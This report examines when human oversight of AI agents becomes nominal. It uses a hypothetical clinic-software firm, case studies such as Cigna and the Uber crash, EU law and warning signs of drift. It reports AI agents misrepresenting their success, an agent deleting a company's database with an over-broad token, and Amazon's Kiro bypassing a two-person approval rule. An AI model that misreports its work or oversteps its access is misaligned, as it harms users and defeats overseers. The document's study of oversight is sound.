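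Some evidence suggests that thinner supervision has not yet lowered the quality of ordinary code. Engineers at the company now each save about five times as many code changes as in December 2025, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there. If engineers spent the same hours on review, each change would get a fifth of the time. Yet when Wilmers and colleagues compared the agent's code with the person's own, matching by person, month and folder, they found that people deleted or reversed the agent's code no more often. The comparison is careful, but it would be a poor measure of rare, serious faults or of damage that never shows up in the code.

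### How far one company can represent others

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy because it has built its work around AI. That also makes the company unusual. Its staff take up harder problems as soon as a new model arrives, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Anthropic also tripled in size within a year, and it has released no raw data for outsiders to check. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) adds that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary.

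Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. That fits the idea that others will follow, but customers who agree to an interview are probably keener on AI than most companies.

A ratio of 19 to 1 is therefore a poor forecast for Pellworth. The limit on attention is much more likely to apply there, because people read no faster at one company than at another. If Marit had only an hour a day for reviews, Pellworth would reach that limit with far fewer agents.

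### Do summaries relieve the limit or hide it?

When people have more output than they can read, most ask for a summary. If a summary written by the agent cuts Marit's review from 15 minutes to 3, her fan-out rises from 2.3 to 7.7. That gain is real only if the summary includes whatever she would have objected to in the full record.

An agent's summary, like its explanation, will probably repeat any misunderstanding behind the work. Agents also seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions Zhang studied, and Marit can't find such a case by reading the summary more carefully.

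Employees at Anthropic have also built an agent that sorts requests from other agents. This would help because agents are bad at signalling urgency. One engineer compared them to children who demand help as anxiously for a juice box as for a bleeding finger. But a sorter can direct a person's attention to the wrong place. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows the guard whichever camera detects the most movement. In a storm, the guard would see trees waving in the car park. They add that a person may take longer to understand a problem if she doesn't know why the system chose it.

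Marit could test the summaries by reading the full record for a random one in ten. Her average review would then take 4.2 minutes:

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.2

The test would lower her fan-out from 7.7 to 5.8, a loss of about two agents. With five agents, she would complete roughly 100 reviews in an eight-hour day, ten of them in full. If 2% of the summaries were seriously false, she would receive two false ones a day and catch one in a full review about once a week. Within a few months she would know roughly how common they are, but she would still miss nine out of ten.

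## When is human oversight only nominal?

A review that consists mostly of reading an agent's summaries can become nominal oversight, which exists in the procedure but makes little or no difference to what happens. Three tests help to find the point where that happens:

- Time: can the supervisor notice a bad action, understand it and act before the harm is irreversible? If she can't, she can only report the harm afterwards.
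- Detection: does she try to block bad actions more often than good ones? If she doesn't, her decisions contain no information about which actions are bad.
- Difference: would outcomes change if the company removed her review? If they wouldn't, the company would lose nothing but a record that someone had approved the work.

Planted errors, takeover drills and blind comparisons of work before and after review can supply the evidence for all three.

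### Passing one test and failing another

A permission prompt passes the time test because the agent waits for Marit's answer, but she fails the detection test if she approves everything. After a night run, she may spot nearly every bad command when she reads the log in the morning. That oversight fails the time test, because the agent ran the commands hours earlier.

A supervisor can also be quick and perceptive without changing anything, for instance if her manager overrules her.

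Even a reviewer who can't tell harmful commands from harmless ones will stop some harmful ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 commands are harmful and a bored reviewer refuses 100 at random. On average, he stops two harmful commands and 98 harmless ones. Pellworth could get the same protection by automatically cancelling every tenth command.

### Why there is no agreed threshold

The testers in Anthropic's August experiment refused dangerous commands somewhat more often than ordinary users refuse prompts in general, so they probably passed the detection test. But they still let through six dangerous commands in seven. Whether their oversight was nominal depends on what the commands could do. Pellworth could accept a reviewer who catches only one in seven spelling mistakes, but not if the mistakes were deletions of patient records.

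The same review can also be effective against one kind of harm, such as deleted data, but only nominal against another, such as a plausible but mistaken diagnosis.

No measurement can show that a review makes no difference. If a blind comparison of 200 changes found none that Marit's review had improved, the true share she improves could still be as high as 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%. Someone has to decide whether that possible gain is worth her time.

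### Cigna's claim denials

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PXDX at the US health insurer Cigna. An algorithm checks whether Cigna accepts the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it doesn't, a Cigna doctor signs the denial, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

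Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. It declined to answer further questions. When two members sued, Cigna called their lawsuit "highly questionable", The Hospitalist reports.

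Time was short because of the workload, not because the claims were urgent; a bill can wait a week. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim would have received less than ten seconds.

Patients could appeal, but the harm was harder to reverse in practice. Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal. One patient who did, a physician, lost his first appeal over a $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary.

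On the detection test, former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records. If so, they had almost no information that the algorithm hadn't already used. Nobody has published the most useful evidence, which would be how many flagged claims the doctors decided to pay and whether those were the claims the algorithm had wrongly flagged.

The signature probably had little effect on which flagged claims Cigna denied, but it largely determined whether denying them was worthwhile. Cigna had previously paid many small claims because a proper review cost more than the bill. It added a nerve test to the list after estimating in 2014 that it would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million.

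A real review of the claims would have taken much longer. Cigna's target for a different kind of decision, whether to authorise treatment in advance, was four minutes, according to a ProPublica follow-up republished by the doctors' group PNHP. One Cigna doctor recalled colleagues complaining that they couldn't do a good job in that time. Even at four minutes each, 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, compared with the 100 hours they took at 1.2 seconds each.

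None of this proves that most of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. Signing off on an accurate list without review does little harm, but the company then has to check the list's accuracy some other way.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Uber relied on a safety driver behind the wheel to step in if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the findings of its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

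The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reports, but kept changing its classification of her and couldn't predict her path. It recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had disabled the system's own emergency braking because it behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only gradually. *Blind Spot*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the car alerted the driver one second later.

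At 40 miles an hour, the car was then less than four metres from Herzberg, too close for a driver who had waited for the alert to prevent the crash. A driver who was already watching the road had a much better chance. Someone who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly can stop from that speed in about 50 metres, and the car was roughly 100 metres away 5.6 seconds before the impact. A person might not have seen Herzberg that early in the dark, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The driver therefore had enough time to intervene only if they watched the road constantly.

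Fortune (2019) reported that the driver was watching a video on a mobile device. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to the programme and had been looking at a work messaging app. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of safeguards against automation complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. The unit running the tests had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan.

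Streetsblog USA reports that Uber acknowledged underestimating how hard the drivers' task was. The company also changed its software and told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Uber's safety drivers in Arizona made a difference, even though one failed to intervene before the crash. The New York Times reported soon afterward that the cars there were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions, so without anyone at the wheel they would have got into trouble often. The drivers dealt effectively with frequent problems, which also kept them involved, but they were much less reliable when a problem was rare. A manager who looked only at the number of interventions could easily have concluded that supervision was working.

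### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the system combined radar signals, satellite images and other intelligence, and proposed ways to carry out strikes.

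Published accounts agree that US records wrongly listed the school as a military site, but disagree about whether AI made the error worse. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who blame the people who compile target lists. The site had probably been on such a list for a long time. Albergotti thinks AI would be unlikely to make this error, because satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search might have revealed the school.

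In September, Bloomberg published a different account, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. As EconoTimes summarises it, Maven's recommended targets included the school, and some military staff trusted its recommendations too much. The software had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the attack, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

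Outlook India reported the same month that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the investigation than Albergotti's, so they are better evidence of what the investigation found. But both accounts depend on unnamed people. Both could also be largely right, because staff can trust a recommendation too much even when the original mistake was human.

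US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have had longer than that to decide on each target, since many people worked at once and they could examine a fixed site long before the war. Whether more time would have helped depends on how they would have used it. Even an extra day would not have helped if they had only compared the target with the same outdated record again, but an extra half hour spent looking at recent satellite images or searching for the site online might have saved the school.

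The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and flagged it in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The analyst met the detection test seven years early, but the warning had no effect. It is also unclear whether commanders ordered an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence.

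The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but even a conscientious person will approve a target if the record they check it against is false. Judging the review as a whole would require knowing how many proposed targets the reviewers removed and how many of those removals were correct. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without such checks, the armed forces can't know whether their reviewers pass the detection test either.

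### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. This requirement does not apply yet. Amendments in 2026 moved its start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

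An older rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data-protection law. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Under guidance that Europe's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid this rule just by having an employee click "approve". Human involvement must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

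The table compares these requirements with the three tests.

| Requirement | Nearest test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: people can interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop | Time | How soon they must notice a problem |
| AI Act: people can interpret its output, detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias | Detection | What share of bad outputs they must catch |
| AI Act: people can disregard, override or reverse its output | Difference | Whether they ever do |
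| Data protection: a competent reviewer with authority considers all the relevant data | Detection and difference | How often review should change the result |

Both laws mostly concern what a reviewer is able to do. That is sensible up to a point, because a reviewer who never overrides a system may be overseeing a very good one. But a company could satisfy much of Article 14 with a clear display, a training course and a working stop button, and still employ a reviewer who catches only one bad action in seven. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum catch rate.

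The EU's highest court came closer to the difference test in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA produced the scores and banks made the lending decisions, so each could say the other was responsible for the important part. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court considered how much the score determined the outcome, even though somebody at the bank formally made the decision.

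If the former employees' account is accurate, Cigna's procedure would fail the data-protection standard, because the doctors didn't consider the patients' records. Article 14 would help less with these three cases, even if they had happened in Europe after it takes effect. The Act excludes purely military systems and leaves road vehicles mostly to separate legislation. Its list of high-risk uses includes setting prices for health insurance but doesn't clearly include a private insurer's claim denials. Software development isn't on the list, so Article 14 probably wouldn't cover Pellworth's coding agent either.

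### Green's case against oversight rules

The policy researcher Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that lawmakers can make matters worse by requiring human oversight in more places. He reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and compared what the policies require of those people with evidence about what people can do.

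He argues that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them, since they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is. Because the policies still treat their presence as a safeguard, he says, a government can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and answer critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, which gives the system legitimacy it would otherwise lack.

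Cigna is a private company, but its history fits the second step well. State rules meant to protect patients required a doctor's review. A quick signature let Cigna appear to follow those rules while denying claims in bulk. Without it, the company would have had to pay for real reviews or keep paying the small claims.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead. This would have caught an arrangement in which a doctor has ten seconds per claim. Officials can rubber-stamp a written justification just as a doctor can rubber-stamp a denial, but they would review the justification once, in public and with time to read, instead of making thousands of decisions a month.

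### Who gets the blame

A person who can't do the job can still be held responsible for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

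After the Tempe crash, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Uber had removed the second driver, disabled the emergency braking and done little to keep its drivers attentive. The case fits Elish's idea only in part, because the driver had a view of the road and a working brake pedal, and the NTSB thought that her paying attention would probably have made a difference. She was responsible for looking away, but Uber was also responsible because it had given her a job in which people predictably do so.

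Albergotti describes a rush to blame AI in the days after the Minab strike. This drew attention away from the people who had left a database uncorrected for years. When a system is complicated, everyone involved can blame someone or something else.

### What weak review is still good for

Defenders of human review can accept most of this and still want to keep it, because even a poor reviewer catches some errors and may catch some that nothing else would. In the August experiment, the testers stopped six dangerous commands that nothing else stopped. That was a small gain, but it was worth having if one of those commands would have wiped a clinic's records.

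Weak review can also deter or expose repeated misuse. Suppose an employee uses Pellworth's agent to copy patient records, one batch at a time, and a reviewer has the same 13.6% chance of noticing each batch as the testers had of blocking a dangerous command. Over 20 batches, the chance that the reviewer notices at least one is:

1 − 0.864²⁰ = 95%

An employee who knows this may not try. The calculation assumes that the chance of discovery is independent for each batch. Suppose instead that one reviewer in seven reads everything, the others read nothing, and the same reviewer handles all 20 batches. The chance of discovery then stays at about one in seven. The benefit also doesn't extend to a single act that does all its damage at once.

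Naming a reviewer also makes someone in the organisation responsible for answering questions, and gives that person a reason to demand better information. This is a good reason to name Marit as supervisor if she can refuse the job until Pellworth gives her the time and tools to do it. If she can't refuse, naming her puts her in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where she would take the blame for failures she had little control over.

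These replies justify keeping a weak review, but Green mainly objects to using one as a reason to deploy a system. Pellworth could keep Marit's morning review because it catches faults in finished code. Pellworth would make the mistake Green describes if it used that review to justify giving the agent access to the live database overnight.

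## Which warning signs show that control is slipping?

Marit's review at Pellworth weakened without anyone deciding that it should, so nothing prompted anyone to check whether it still worked. Researchers who study industrial accidents have described how competent organisations lose control in this gradual way, and their accounts suggest what a company could watch for before anything goes wrong.

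### How everyday pressure moves an organisation

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures work as movement within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Within these limits, people keep trying small changes to how they do their jobs. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and over time both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary.

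People notice cost and workload every day, but they may not notice the safety boundary until they cross it. When Marit allowed the test commands in April, she immediately had fewer interruptions. If the change also made her work less safe, she had no way to notice, because nothing went wrong that day or the next. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build, defend and test software, identifies speed as another pressure. When a machine can fix a flaw in seconds, waiting for a person's approval becomes the bottleneck, and the paper predicts that companies will remove the approval step for that reason.

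Extra safeguards can hide the movement. If several defences protect a system, someone can break one of them without any visible effect, and Rasmussen argues that such defences tend to decay under cost pressure. Whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on what other people have done to the remaining defences. His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, after separate decisions about the ship's design, its cargo, passenger numbers and the timetable had each used up some of the safety margin. At Pellworth, Marit reads less because an automated reviewer checks every command. If the reviewer's supplier, like Anthropic, tells customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, Marit and the supplier are each relying on the other's check.

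Rasmussen drew on court reports about disasters such as Chernobyl and the Bhopal chemical leak. These cases are good evidence that steady pressure can end in disaster, but they can't establish how often it does, because a company that drifts without a disaster never appears in a court report. His model also gives only the direction of drift, so Pellworth would have to measure how far it had drifted.

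### How exceptions become normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because its rubber-like seals, called O-rings, failed. NASA had known for years that flights were damaging these seals, but kept flying. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) explains this as the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from a safety standard because it has repeatedly caused no harm.

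Engineers would find damage after a shuttle flight and treat it as a sign of danger, then analyse it and classify it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight returned safely, their decision became a precedent for accepting similar damage, and later more damage. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers also made repairs that seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

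Vaughan had expected to find misconduct, since the official inquiry described managers who broke rules to keep to the schedule, but she changed her mind after reading the archives. In 1985, NASA placed a formal launch constraint on the boosters, and a manager waived it before each of that year's remaining flights. A waiver at NASA was a signed document recording that engineers had carried out an extra review, but the inquiry took it to mean that the manager had ignored the constraint. An inspector looking for broken rules would have found little wrong. The same would be true at Pellworth, where someone with the authority to grant each permission had done so.

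Marit's January instructions told the agent to leave patient records alone. Suppose that in June it corrects a badly formatted phone number in one record because the error made a test fail. Marit investigates, finds the new number is right, and decides formatting fixes are acceptable. In September the agent merges two records for the same patient. A wrong merge could send one patient's appointments to another, but to Marit it seems a small step from the phone number fix. By November the agent merges dozens of records a week, and she no longer remarks on it. She had evidence for each decision, but she compared each new case with the last exception instead of the original instruction.

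The warnings at NASA were also hard to interpret at the time. Several undamaged flights might follow a damaged one, and once damage became frequent it seemed routine. Senior managers saw less of the evidence. The pre-launch review involved thick packets of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level, but only two pages and ten minutes by the top level.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in which a machine gained authority. Boeing first designed flight software for the 737 MAX to act only in rare, steeply nose-up situations. During development, the company expanded what the software could do and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In 2018 and 2019, faulty data led the software to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft, and both crashed.

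Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are drifting in the same way, but accept that they can't prove it. Full evidence of normalisation exists only after a failure, and an organisation that relaxes its rules may have learned that they were too strict. As a partial test, Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at what prompts the changes, since learning should follow new safety information and normalisation should follow competitive pressure.

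The test suggests drift at Pellworth. The main changes followed an urgent fault, repetitive prompts and a supplier's offer, not a safety test. The changes may still have been sound, but Pellworth learned nothing about safety before making them.

### Automation surprises

A supervisor may keep paying attention and still lose track of what the machine is doing. An automation surprise occurs when an automatic system does something its operators didn't expect, or fails to do something they did. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked airline pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 to describe these surprises. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots hadn't updated the flight computer. The aircraft later flew past the point where it should have started descending. When the pilots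 began the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path.

In a survey by the researcher Earl Wiener, about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods later found much the same on the 737, but only 135 of the 887 pilots they contacted replied, and pilots who had a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply. Their survey is therefore better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how often they occur.

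*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) concludes that surprises are most likely when a machine acts without an immediate instruction, people don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Pellworth's night runs meet the first condition and probably the other two.

Woods and Sarter also found that crews usually discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the displays, so they sometimes had too little time to recover. Pellworth should therefore record how Marit finds out about each surprise. She may still have time to act if she spots an odd command in the log, but if she learns of it when a clinic calls to say its reminders have stopped, the harm has begun. Most surprises in the cockpit had no serious consequences, so a company can collect many harmless examples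 before it has an accident.

### Nine signs and their innocent explanations

Each of these signs can have a harmless cause, so a company should treat it as a reason to investigate.

| Warning sign | Measure | Mechanism | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time falls while tasks grow | Minutes of review per 100 changed lines | Other work and approval fatigue crowd out reading | Better tests leave less to check by hand |
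| Catch rate falls | Share of planted errors the supervisor refuses | Her attention moves elsewhere, or she becomes reluctant to refuse | The latest planted errors were harder |
| Interventions fall but errors don't | Interventions, compared with faults a second engineer finds in a random sample | She no longer looks, or expects something else to catch the fault | She has stopped making corrections that never helped |
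| Permissions widen and nobody withdraws any | Permissions added and removed each month | Adding one ends a nuisance, while removing one brings no visible benefit | The company has agreed to give the agent a bigger job |
| Temporary exceptions persist | Days past the agreed end date | Each harmless day makes the exception seem more normal | The work took longer and someone renewed the exception on the record |
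| The supervisor relies on the agent's own summary | Share of reviews in which she opens the changes or the log | The summary is quicker to read and usually sounds right | Random checks show that the summaries match the full record |
| The agent's actions surprise the supervisor | Surprises per week, and wrong answers when a colleague pauses the agent and asks what it will do next | Feedback is weak and she misunderstands how the agent works | The model or the task is new, or people have begun to report surprises more readily |
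| Manual skill declines | Time and score in takeover drills | She gets too little practice | The latest drill was harder |
| Nobody can say who approved the agent's current authority | Share of permissions with a named approver and a date | Different people granted it in small steps | Someone did approve it, but the record is missing |

Some innocent explanations for warning signs are credible. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged, looking for harm that was as serious as deleting rows from a live database and that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose the two modes for different work, and the figures don't cover sessions that the system never flagged, but they are still a reason not to assume that fewer human decisions mean more harm.

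#### Which signs come early

A company can measure all nine signs before anyone gets hurt, although comparing interventions with errors requires someone to find the errors before customers do. Incidents, complaints and emergency restorations from backup also matter, but they are late signs, and a company that waits for them will discover failures in its supervision only after they have affected customers.

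Warning signs in permissions can appear especially early, because an exception may persist for months before an agent uses it. They are also the easiest to overlook, since the agent's daily work doesn't change. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built with the coding tool Cursor, that was doing a routine task for the company PocketOS. It used an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed destructive commands on the live system, and in about nine seconds the agent deleted the company's database and the backups stored with it. A list of what each token allowed could have revealed the danger at any time before then.

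#### How good the evidence is

The falling catch rate has the best experimental support, from the flight simulations and Anthropic's August experiment. The evidence for three other signs is less direct. Simulator studies and surveys have documented automation surprises, but they don't establish how many a week should worry a company. The coin-flip trial showed that an agent can influence an expert's judgement, which is a reason to worry about reliance on its summaries. It is still uncertain from the studies of pilots and doctors how much skill people lose by supervising.

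Falling review time is a less certain sign, because those experiments measured what people noticed, not how long they read. A supervisor can spend ten minutes on a change while thinking about something else. The number of interventions is an even weaker sign, since it can fall when supervision improves and also when it collapses.

The signs about permissions, exceptions and missing approval come mainly from accounts of accidents. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public databases and found 44 in which authority granted for one purpose spread to other activities. In December 2025, for instance, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in, and a cloud service in mainland China went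 down for about 13 hours. This was at least the second such disruption in a few months, and Amazon tightened its review only afterwards.

Cases like this one show that inherited authority can cause serious harm. But researchers can't use them to measure how well a growing list of permissions predicts that harm, because the databases contain only publicly reported failures. To measure that, they would have to follow many companies, including those where permissions grew and no harm followed.

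### Twelve months at Pellworth

Suppose Pellworth had tracked its agent from January. The agent submits about 400 changes a month, or 20 each working day, and a colleague plants 20 errors among them each month. The approval rate leaves out the planted errors. An incident is a fault that a clinic notices.

| Month | Lines per change | Minutes of review per change | Approval rate | Incidents | Planted errors caught, out of 20 |
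|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 12 | 95% | 0 | 16 |
| February | 60 | 12 | 95% | 1 | 17 |
| March | 70 | 11 | 96% | 0 | 15 |
| April | 80 | 10 | 95% | 0 | 15 |
| May | 90 | 8 | 96% | 0 | 13 |
| June | 100 | 7 | 96% | 1 | 12 |
| July | 110 | 6 | 96% | 0 | 11 |
| August | 120 | 6 | 97% | 0 | 10 |
| September | 140 | 5 | 97% | 0 | 8 |
| October | 150 | 4 | 97% | 0 | 7 |
| November | 170 | 4 | 97% | 0 | 6 |
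| December | 180 | 3 | 97% | 0 | 5 |

A manager who saw only the approval rate and the number of incidents would be pleased, because Marit approves slightly more of the agent's work than she did in January and no clinic has noticed a fault since June.

Meanwhile, the changes have tripled in size and she spends a quarter as long on each, so her review time per 100 lines has fallen from 20 minutes to 1.7. She caught 48 of the 60 planted errors (80%) from January to March, but only 18 of 60 (30%) from October to December. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 68% to 89% and 19% to 43%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Single-month figures are much less informative, and the fall from 17 in February to 15 in March could easily be luck.

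#### Why the healthy figures barely moved

Suppose 1% of the agent's 400 real changes a month contain a serious fault. If Marit catches 80% of these four faulty changes, she refuses 3.2 a month, and if she catches 30%, she refuses 1.2. Losing most of her ability to catch faults therefore raises her approval rate by only two changes in 400, or half a percentage point.

The incident count is slow to respond as well. In a quarter with 12 serious faults, 2.4 get past her at the old catch rate and 8.4 at the new one. Suppose a clinic notices one in ten of these within the quarter. The expected number of incidents from October to December is then:

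12 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.84

Even if Pellworth let through three and a half times as many faults as before and averaged 0.84 incidents a quarter, it would still have about a 43% chance of a quarter with none.

#### Earned trust or lost control

If the agent had become much more reliable, Marit's shorter reviews could be a sensible response. To find out, Pellworth needs to know how often the agent's work contains serious faults before Marit reviews it. A second engineer can estimate this by closely checking a random sample of that work.

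| | Marit's catch rate holds | Marit's catch rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes fewer serious faults | Earned trust | A better agent with a weaker check on it |
| The agent makes as many as before | A working check, but no new reason to trust the agent | Lost control |

Trust in an agent is earned only if the agent has improved and its supervisor can still tell when it fails. If the agent had halved its fault rate to 0.5%, it would make six serious faults a quarter. At a catch rate of 30%, Marit would miss 4.2 of them, up from 2.4 at the start of the year. The fault rate would have to fall below about 0.3% to make up for the weaker review.

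Pellworth will probably learn that the review has weakened long before it learns whether the agent has improved. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% fault rate from a 0.5% one at the usual 5% significance level, the second engineer would have to check about 4,700 changes from each period, which is nearly a year's output. In December the company has good evidence that the review has weakened but almost none that the agent has improved, so it has no grounds for calling the change earned trust.

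The same number of faults could also do much more damage in December than in January, because by December the agent works on live patient records overnight.

#### What a single indicator would get wrong

If Pellworth relied on the approval rate or the incident count, it would probably give the agent more authority in December, when Marit's review is weakest.

Relying on review time alone could also lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose review time had fallen by the same amount because new tests did much of the checking, and Marit still caught 16 of 20 planted errors. Requiring her to spend 12 minutes on each change again would add three hours of work a day for little or no gain.

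The catch rate is the best single figure in the table, but it covers only the finished changes that reach Marit, not the commands the agent runs overnight.

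## What should change when measurements show weak control?

By December, Pellworth knows that Marit misses most planted errors and that nobody watches the agent overnight. Pellworth should first revoke the agent's overnight access to live patient records, because it has no evidence that anyone would stop a harmful command at night. Then it has to choose a lasting remedy, and telling Marit to concentrate is unlikely to be enough.

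A company has four main alternatives, which it can combine.

| Response | How it could help | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign human review | People make fewer decisions and think harder about each | Experiments, mostly on other tasks | Staff time and annoyance |
| Use an automated reviewer | A model checks actions without getting tired | Suppliers' data and some outside tests | People decide less, and the model misses things too |
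| Make authority conditional | Permissions lapse when the evidence for them does | One simulated prototype | Regular testing and some false alarms |
| Limit the agent's reach | A missed error does less damage | Tests in sealed-off environments | Setup work, and jobs the agent can no longer do |

### Redesigning human review

Pellworth could decide which actions need approval based on what they might damage and whether anyone could undo them. At December's volume, about 40 of the agent's 4,000 daily actions are irreversible. If only those needed approval, Marit could spend two minutes on each and finish in 80 minutes. She could then review the rest in larger units, such as a whole plan or a finished change.

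Fewer prompts may not be enough, though, as the experiment on self-written permission rules showed. The prompts also have to make people think.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI adviser, right 75% of the time, immediately showed some of them its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to make their own decision first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the adviser picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it about 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the others.

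The delay and extra effort helped, but they didn't restore independent judgement. In those same cases, 27% of the people who had to decide, click or wait found the right ingredient, compared with 8% of those who saw the suggestion immediately and 49% of those who had no AI. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a supplier that chooses its design by customer satisfaction would probably drop the most effective one. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

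For a few important fixes each week, Marit could write down her own diagnosis before she opens the agent's. This should help most when she would otherwise not have formed a view. It may help less once she hears a good argument, since many analysts in the coin-flip trial gave up a preference they had already stated.

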